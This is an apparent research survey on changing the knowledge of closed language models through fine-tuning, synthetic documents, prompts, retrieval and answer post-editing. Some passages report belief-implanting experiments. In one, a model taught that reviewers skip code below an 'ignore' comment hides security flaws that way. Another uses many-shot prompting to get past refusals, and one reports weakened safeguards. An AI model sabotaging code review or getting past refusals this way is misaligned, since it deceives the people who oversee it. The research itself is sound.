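The news came from Associated Press articles published in September 2024, after the models' training data ended. The medical updates were real guideline changes, while the code updates used invented function names. For the medical and code updates, the researchers kept only questions on which the model still followed the old guideline or knew the old name. The full benchmark has 625 training questions and 1,075 test questions, but the medical and code runs each used a sample of 50 facts. For news, the method description gives 50 facts, while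 the dataset summary lists 150.

The researchers trained each model on the question-answer pairs for up to 30 epochs for new facts and 20 for updates, and left the other settings close to the providers' defaults. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the expected one. The table gives the best score that each model reached at any number of epochs, which is somewhat generous because a customer would have to choose that number in advance:

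| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, trained question | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 66% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| People, trained question | 100% | 99% | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| People, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Medical, trained question | 96% | 60% | 72% | 16% | 26% |
| Medical, clinical case | 54% | 36% | 30% | 16% | 22% |
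| Code, trained question | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Code, used in a program | 18% | 6% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Generalization across the five models averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for updates. The OpenAI models learned most of the trained answers but often failed when the questions were reworded, while the Gemini models hardly learned the trained answers. Without the Gemini models, the averages rise to about 60% and 25%.

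Even after training, the Gemini models usually replied that they knew of no such person when asked about the fictional people. Wu and colleagues suspect that Google's fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to refuse such questions. The Gemini results are therefore evidence of how Google's fine-tuning service performed at its default settings in 2024, but not of whether Gemini's knowledge can be changed. The models' medical scores may not reflect learning either, because some clinical cases need little more than a yes or no, which a model can guess.

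The OpenAI results show how narrow this kind of training is. For a question q with an answer made up of the tokens a₁ to a_T, it lowers

−Σₜ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

The model learns only to produce the answer after the same question, so nothing in the file teaches it which parts of the question matter. As a result, the same edit could fail on a paraphrase and wrongly apply to a different event. After training, GPT-4o gave the right temperature for the original Dodger Stadium question but answered 93 degrees when the question was reworded. When the researchers changed the year to one in the future, it still said 103 degrees, although it should have declined to answer. Across the news questions, the three OpenAI models handled changed dates correctly only 4% to 10% of the time.

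The models were no better at reasoning from the new facts. One test used questions such as whether a person whose weight the model had learned was over 150 pounds. Guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 38% to 45% for GPT-4o mini and from 57% to 61% for GPT-4o, but fell from 63% to 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Accuracy on questions that compared two people did not improve consistently.

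Wu and colleagues also tried three other training formats for the news facts: a sentence with the answer masked, a plain statement of the fact as the model's reply, and the same reply with an instruction to learn the fact. None did better than question-answer pairs. Masking, the best of the three, scored only 40% on the original questions and 25% on the reworded ones.

GPT-4o mini generalized much better than GPT-4o to reworded questions. The researchers suggest that smaller models memorize new information more easily, but both models scored 100% on the trained news questions, so memorization doesn't explain the gap. The results are weak evidence that size makes editing harder, because OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes and its default settings could suit some models better than others.

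### GPT-4.1 trained on synthetic chats

Slocum and colleagues got a very different result with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They could not train on documents through the API, so they generated user-assistant chats that treated a false claim as true. A language model listed kinds of conversation where the claim could come up, proposed specific chats of each kind, and wrote them. In one, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reliable sources on cake baking. The assistant replies that professional bakers universally use 450°F, gives reasons, and cites well-known textbooks.

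The researchers had already tested this approach on Llama 3.3 70B. Chats worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides of the conversation, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's replies, which is the only option OpenAI's service offers.

Even so, the GPT-4.1 models strongly adopted the false claims, the largest model most of all. Slocum and colleagues say SDF worked best on the largest and most capable models they tested. They report the GPT-4.1 scores only in a chart. Their comparison of model sizes used six false facts on the open models, but they don't give a separate number for the GPT-4.1 experiment or say how many chats it used.

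The test was probably easier for GPT-4.1 than for the open models, because GPT-4.1 had been trained to give the false claim in replies to users, while the open models had been trained only on documents containing it. The GPT-4.1 result is good evidence that customers can change a closed model's answers across many conversations, but weaker evidence of belief depth.

### Claude models changed from inside Anthropic

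Wang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed the version of SDF that Slocum and colleagues later built on. They used it on three closed models, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without having to work around an API. For most experiments, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 40,000 documents per claim.

Of the 12 false claims implanted in the model, four were about events after its knowledge cutoff, four were about earlier events, and four were egregiously false. One claim about an earlier event was that a Delaware judge had upheld Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, when she had struck it down. Two of the egregiously false claims were that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that the results of arithmetic depend on location.

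SDF implanted all but the least plausible claims. Like Llama, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cubic law to solve a physics problem but could still identify it as false, in this case when it was given the true and false accounts side by side. Scores on this test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. When the system prompt contained the true account, the model mostly chose the true answer on multiple-choice questions, but its open-ended answers changed much less.

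Access to model internals also let the researchers build a truth probe from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. The probe was about 95% accurate on simple statements about other subjects, but on the implanted topics it classified many false statements as true and many true ones as false.

To study the effect of capability, Wang and colleagues trained all three Claude models on the egregious claims. Overall belief in the claims stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, so these results can't show up to what parameter count the method holds. Wang and colleagues also tested a family of models with the same architecture and training text that differed only in scale, which is a better controlled comparison than most studies of editing and size. Scores on the two tests that set the true account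 against the false one stayed level or rose with size.

Training Claude 3.5 Haiku on the 12 claims barely changed its scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, and further training on mathematics did not weaken the claims. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on false information about four dangerous topics, including how to make methamphetamine. When they used a prompt with 400 examples to get past its refusals, it almost always gave the false information instead of the true. But its score on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, fell from 0.96 to 0.90. An automated attack that had failed on the original model also worked on the retrained models, so the training may have weakened their safeguards.

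Another experiment showed that a model can act on a claim it would reject if asked. Wang and colleagues used SDF to teach a model the false claim that human reviewers always skip code below an "ignore" comment, and instructed it to hide security flaws in its code. The model sometimes added such comments, even though it almost always recognised the claim as false in the side-by-side test. Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so SDF was not needed for this task.

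### Why the results disagree

The most obvious difference is the amount of training text. If a question and its answer take up 40 tokens, training for 30 epochs uses 1,200 tokens per fact, and only the few answer tokens count towards the loss. The standard SDF recipe uses about 20 million tokens per claim, roughly 17,000 times as many.

Variety probably also matters. Slocum and colleagues tested this on open models by using fewer documents and repeating each one more often, keeping the amount of training constant. For plausible claims, using far fewer documents did not weaken the effect. For one egregious claim, cutting the number from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the score on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%. Even the smaller set was much more varied than the single question-answer pair that FineTuneBench used for each fact. Training on several wordings of each question might have fixed many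 of FineTuneBench's failures on paraphrases, but none of its four training formats did this.

A newer generation of models is a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini, one of the models in FineTuneBench, through OpenAI's API. To get around the restriction to assistant replies, they made every user message the single word "DOCTAG" and every reply a complete synthetic document. The model then favoured false claims that contradicted its earlier knowledge. In FineTuneBench, after training on question-answer pairs, the same model used only 18% of the new function names in code and applied 54% of the medical updates. Training on large amounts of varied text can therefore change an older closed model too, although the two studies used different facts and tests.

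This workaround seriously damaged GPT-4o mini's general abilities. Wang and colleagues blame the unusual training format, since the same documents had little effect on the abilities of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. API restrictions may therefore make an edit more harmful without preventing it. Training on ordinary chats might do less damage, but Slocum and colleagues report no general-ability scores for GPT-4.1, and FineTuneBench does not measure general ability either.

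Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on the renaming of chi2 to chi_squared, it wrote code with a function called chi2_stat. Wu and colleagues counted this as a failure because the function name was wrong. Slocum and colleagues dropped ambiguous answers, so they might not have counted an answer that matched neither name. But scoring can't explain every failure. When asked about a healthy 72-year-old, GPT-4o recommended the RSV vaccine from age 60, which was the old guideline and would fail under either scoring method.

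*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates part of the work on Claude, argues that measurement is the main problem in this field. Models have many belief-like tendencies that may be inconsistent with each other, so a method can look better or worse depending on which one a test measures.

The effect of size remains unexplained. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o when both were trained on question-answer pairs, but the largest GPT-4.1 model did best when the training data was synthetic chats. Larger models may gain more from varied text, or OpenAI's default settings may have suited GPT-4o badly. To find out, researchers would have to train a small and a large model from the same series on the same facts with both kinds of data, and score all the results the same way.

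### OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service

Outside researchers have little time left to run that experiment with OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company told developers on May 7, 2026 that organisations that had not fine-tuned a model before could no longer start doing so on its self-serve platform. Further limits took effect on July 2, and OpenAI will accept no new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

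OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists only the April 2025 versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for this kind of training. It recommends fine-tuning for classification, translation, fixed output formats and correcting failures to follow instructions, but does not mention adding facts. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February post on a Microsoft blog, said existing customers could continue to fine-tune the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's Foundry platform.

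GPT-4.1 is the newest OpenAI model in these experiments and the newest that OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6, so the models outsiders can train are two generations behind. Unless OpenAI offers fine-tuning for GPT-6, outside researchers cannot check whether training on synthetic chats would change it as strongly as it changed GPT-4.1.

Providers can still run such tests on their own models. Anthropic has since used synthetic documents to teach values instead of facts, in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 or on the base models behind them. Together with reinforcement learning and training on examples of good replies, the documents made the models misbehave less often in situations unlike those in their training. This is some evidence that SDF still changes behaviour in the next generation of Claude, but the experiments did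 not test whether it could replace a particular fact.

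## Systems whose weights cannot be touched: prompts, retrieval and rewritten answers

Where a provider offers no fine-tuning, customers control only the text that goes into a model and what they do with its output. They can put a new fact in the prompt, retrieve it from a store when a question needs it, or have a second model correct the answer. These methods work the same way whatever the closed model's size or design, so they avoid the technical obstacles to using ROME and AlphaEdit. Their success depends mainly on whether the model uses the new fact. Current closed models usually do, with some important exceptions.

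### Wording the edit and finding the right one

*Cortex* (2026) makes in-context edits with system prompts that differ by model family. It instructs Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS models to prioritize a list of "Updated Facts" over any conflicting knowledge and to answer unrelated questions normally. It instructs Qwen3 models to act as an observer from a parallel timeline in which the listed facts are true, and never to mention the prompt. These differences suggest that a prompt that works on one model family may not work on another.

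Listing facts in the prompt becomes impractical as the list grows. If each fact takes 20 tokens, 10,000 facts add 200,000 tokens to every question. Retrieval avoids this by adding only the stored facts most similar to the question. In the WikiBigEdit tests, however, it often missed one of the facts when a question needed two.

An editor can also choose which worked examples to include. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (Nafee, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small retrieval model to pick them, rewarding it when the edit succeeded. The retriever leaves out examples of little value, so easy edits get shorter prompts. On CounterFact, this improved edit success by up to 17.1% and cut response time by 41.6%.

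### postEdit: correcting the answer afterwards

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) present *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models* as the first formal treatment of editing a model when only its text output is available. They object to existing methods because prompts reveal the edits to the provider, and because both IKE and SERAC change the style of the answer as well as the fact.

The postEdit method leaves the prompt unchanged. The closed model first answers the user's question. A retriever on the customer's side then picks the stored edit most similar to the question. A second model, the post-editor, receives the question, that edit and the original answer, and writes either a corrected answer or a marker to keep the original. The retriever always returns an edit, even for an unrelated question, so the post-editor has to determine whether the edit applies.

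In one test, the edit moved Howard Glacier from Antarctica to Europe. ChatGPT's original answer placed the glacier in the northern part of the Antarctic Peninsula. The post-editor changed this to Europe, "in the northern part of the continent", while IKE answered only "Europe".

The post-editor was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. To train it, Song and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to questions inside and outside the scope of sample edits. GPT-4 rewrote the answers that should change, and the post-editor learned to output the marker for the others. Removing reworded questions from the training data cut the post-editor's score on such questions from 92.1% to 12.9%, and removing out-of-scope questions cut its score on those from 99.4% to 4.7%.

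The researchers could not get the probabilities behind CounterFact's usual scores from ChatGPT, so they used measures based on text alone. For a question within an edit's scope, the textual editing score is

TE = ½[c(new) + 1 − c(old)],

where c is 1 if the answer contains the given object and 0 if it does not. "Howard Glacier is in Europe" scores 1, but "Howard Glacier is in Europe, not Antarctica" scores only ½, although it states the new fact just as clearly. The semantic editing score reduces this problem by using a language-inference model to judge whether the question and answer together imply the new fact and contradict the old one. For questions outside the scope, both scores reward keeping the original fact.

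Song and colleagues also measured how much of the original style survived. They masked the words related to the edit and compared the rest of the answer with the original. These are the semantic scores for ChatGPT on CounterFact:

| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Out-of-scope question | Style retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | 83.1% | 84.6% | 62.0% | 53.1% |
| IKE | 93.2% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 53.4% |
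| SERAC | 94.6% | 87.3% | 96.2% | 75.7% |
| postEdit | 92.5% | 92.1% | 99.4% | 95.9% |

IKE and SERAC do slightly better than postEdit on the edited question, while postEdit is better at handling rewordings and leaving other answers unchanged. The style scores probably overstate postEdit's practical advantage, because a one-word answer such as "Europe" is correct and may be all the user wants. On zsRE, whose unrelated questions are easier to recognise, postEdit averaged 97.2% on the semantic editing score and SERAC averaged 97.0%.

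The same post-editor also worked, without retraining, on Google's PaLM 2 and on Llama-2-70B-chat. IKE did much worse on the Llama model, which often refused to base its answers on facts that contradicted its existing knowledge. postEdit avoids these refusals because it never gives the new fact to the base model.

But this also means that the base model cannot reason from the new fact. If it plans a trip around a museum's old location, the post-editor has to find and correct every part of the plan that depends on that location. In a simple case, an edit moved a band's home city from Manchester to Bilbao, and the post-editor also changed the band's country from England to Spain. But Song and colleagues tested only question answering and did not score such consequences separately.

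The privacy argument for postEdit is that a company's edits may contain information it does not want to give the provider. IKE sends the provider the relevant edit and a set of examples with each question, whereas postEdit keeps the edits on the customer's side. The provider still receives the users' questions, which may reveal some of the same information. SERAC can also keep edits private if its second model runs locally, so the argument favours local processing in general, not only postEdit.

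### Prompts and weight edits on the same open models

Researchers can compare prompting directly with weight editing only on models whose weights they can change. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 12 methods and SCR, the retrieval method that did best in Ren and colleagues' experiments. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Ren and colleagues' later scores for AlphaEdit and the reasoning model match those in this benchmark, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

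The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a full series of edits. The WikiData set contains false facts about popular subjects. Portability covers aliases, reversed relations and reasoning from the new fact. ICE, like IKE, supplies the fact in the prompt.

| Method | zsRE reliability | zsRE portability | zsRE locality | WikiData reliability | WikiData portability | WikiData locality |
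|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7% | 3.7% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 3.9% | 30.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 30.5% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| IKE | 95.9% | 52.4% | 4.7% | 60.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| ICE | 74.8% | 53.8% | 27.9% | 75.7% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 46.4% | 16.0% | 88.2% | 32.9% | 28.4% |

He et al. gave IKE and ICE the right fact for every question, so a longer series of edits could not hurt them. SCR had to find the fact itself, which makes it the fairer comparison with AlphaEdit. It still beat AlphaEdit by 15 points on zsRE reliability, 58 points on WikiData reliability, and a large margin on portability. Most other weight-editing methods scored at or near zero after the full series.

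The locality scores are less useful. ICE raised zsRE locality from 14.3% to 27.9%, which could not happen if the score measured only how many original answers stayed the same. It seems to count correct answers instead, so a prompt that helps the model answer correctly can hide changes to other answers. IKE's score fell to 4.7%, consistent with the side effects that Yao and colleagues found.

He et al. also tested edits about whole events, each described in several connected statements. After a series of these edits, portability on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 53.0% with SCR, 14.2% with AlphaEdit and 7.1% without editing. The prompting methods received the original description, while the weight-editing methods received simple facts that GPT-4o had extracted from it, so information lost in that extraction may explain some of the gap.

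Retrieval and prompting did much better than weight edits on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But larger closed models have more knowledge that can conflict with a supplied fact, and their developers may have trained them to treat unsupported claims differently.

### When closed models accept or reject a supplied fact

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this on three closed models and two open ones through their APIs. It used 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film or wrote a book, each paired with a one-sentence false answer. In some runs, the false sentence came just before the question. In others, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. For 100 of the questions, the prompt also warned that the sentence might be wrong and told the model to use its own knowledge.

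The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

| Model | False fact before the question | False fact after the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

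A single sentence in the prompt changed DeepSeek-V3's answer 96% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than any mixture-of-experts model in the locate-then-edit experiments, so prompting, at least, carries over to very large models.

The edit was less reliable once a model had already given an answer, especially about well-known subjects. In that test, Claude gave the false answer to 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia but only 71.7% of those about the most-viewed ones. GPT-5.5 had similar rates, at 94.6% and 71.0%. A company may therefore get better results by putting a correction at the start of a conversation than by adding it partway through.

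These figures may overstate how readily a false sentence overrides the models' stored knowledge. Without the false sentence, the three closed models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the sentence often contradicted a wrong answer or a guess. Repeating a false name is also much easier than using it in a longer task.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found more resistance when they used passages instead of single sentences. They told GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than when the passage agreed with it, the largest gap among the six models they tested. One implausible claim was that a dance party made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos.

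The opposite instruction, which told GPT-5.2 to use its own knowledge, also failed. The model was 89.2% accurate with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and only 33.7% with a plausible one. GPT-5.5 showed near-perfect resistance under a similar instruction, possibly because the tests differed. Sun and colleagues drew their plausible passages from questions with more than one defensible answer, while Jeripity Venkata used a single false sentence and warned that it might contain errors.

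A model can also reject a true update. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, that the year was 2025. Its replies accused him of trying to trick it, even after he showed it news articles and search screenshots, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that it accepted the date once it had access to live information.

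*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a less obvious failure in the same model. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model treated it as part of an imagined future and edited the user's newsletter as if it were fiction. A test that only asked the model for the date could have counted the date update as a success. These individual cases don't show how often the problem occurs, but they matter because adding events after the training cutoff is one of the main reasons to edit a model.

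### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

A developer can train a model to take supplied facts more seriously. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on about 497,000 synthetic documents covering 1,025 facts, most of them false. Each document came after a system message that stated its fact inside a special tag. Afterwards, they could use the tag to supply a fact the model had never seen, without retraining the model.

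The goal was for the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge, so an answer counted as a success only if it followed the fact and never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

The improvement was smaller when a user challenged the fact. In one test, the user asked whether the claim was accurate and then twice said that reliable sources contradicted it. The original model asserted the false fact throughout in 0.6% of conversations. The trained model did so in 47%, and in 55% after further training that rewarded it for using facts without mentioning the prompt.

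The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary prompting. The original model received the fact in an unfamiliar tag without any instruction to accept it, unlike the models in *Cortex*. The scoring also counted answers as failures if they used the fact but mentioned its source. That makes sense for Sutradhar and Roger, who wanted to make a model believe something false during safety tests, but a company updating a product may prefer the model to cite its source.

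The method also worked less well on a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B followed the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without mentioning the prompt. Most of its apparent belief therefore came from following the tag. One larger model isn't enough to establish a trend with size.

Outsiders can use this approach only where a provider offers fine-tuning. Even then, they would have to adapt it to a service such as OpenAI's, which trains only on assistant replies. The provider could train a model once and let each customer supply different facts.

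### Does changing the text count as editing?

Researchers do not agree on whether prompting a model or rewriting its answers counts as model editing. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) defines knowledge editing as a change from weights θ to θ + Δθ, which would exclude both. But its comparison of editing methods includes SERAC, which leaves the original weights unchanged. Song and colleagues define editing by its effect on outputs, a definition that includes both methods. Answers within the edit's scope should change, and all others should stay the same.

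The case for the broader definition is that users see only the answers. Changing the weights does not guarantee that a model has absorbed a fact either, as AlphaEdit's low portability scores show. Prompt edits are also easy to inspect and reverse, because removing the text restores the model's original behavior.

The objection is that the model still has its old knowledge. When told to use that knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer only 7.6% of the time, even though the false sentence was still in the prompt. Anyone who uses the model without the prompt also gets the old fact. On Llama 3.3 70B, sustained argument overturned a prompted fact more easily than one implanted by SDF.

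This objection matters little in practice to a company that wants its customer-service system to give a new opening time, because the company controls the prompts and can check the answers. The objection is decisive if the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, since a user who gets around the prompt can still reach that knowledge. postEdit is even further from changing the model, because the closed model never receives the new fact and postEdit edits only the product built around it.

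### What outsiders can test through text

The table shows which tests from small open models outsiders can repeat on a closed one:

| Test from open models | Possible through text alone? |
|---|---|
| New answer on the edited and reworded questions | Yes |
| Other answers before and after the edit | Yes |
| Use of the fact in reasoning, code or debate | Yes |
| Same fact asked about with a photograph | Yes, if the model accepts images |
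| CounterFact's comparison of two probabilities | Only if the API returns them, or roughly by repeated sampling |
| Truth probes, causal tracing and routing shift | No |
| Damage from thousands of weight edits | No |

Repeated sampling is a poor way to estimate which of two answers is more probable when both are rare. Suppose a model gives the new answer 2% of the time and the old one 1% of the time. An outsider would need about 1,200 responses to a single question before the difference between the rates was twice its standard error. Checking whether the model writes the new answer is usually more practical.

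A model's output text also cannot establish why it gives the new answer. Sutradhar and Roger examined this in Qwen3-8B by translating its internal vectors into words and counting terms such as "false" and "incorrect". At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such terms among its top ten for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. For the trained model, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. This suggests the trained model no longer marked the tagged claims as false. But training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, so the measure may have become less sensitive. Outsiders can't run this check on a closed model because they can't access its internal vectors.

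Automated scoring can also be biased by the judge model's own knowledge. Sun and colleagues found that this can happen when the correct answer under the test's rules contradicts what the judge has learned, and they switched to multiple-choice questions for most of their tasks. Many black-box editing tests use deliberately false facts, which makes them especially prone to this problem. An outsider can reduce the bias by giving the judge the expected answer, asking only whether the response matches it, and having people check a sample of the results.
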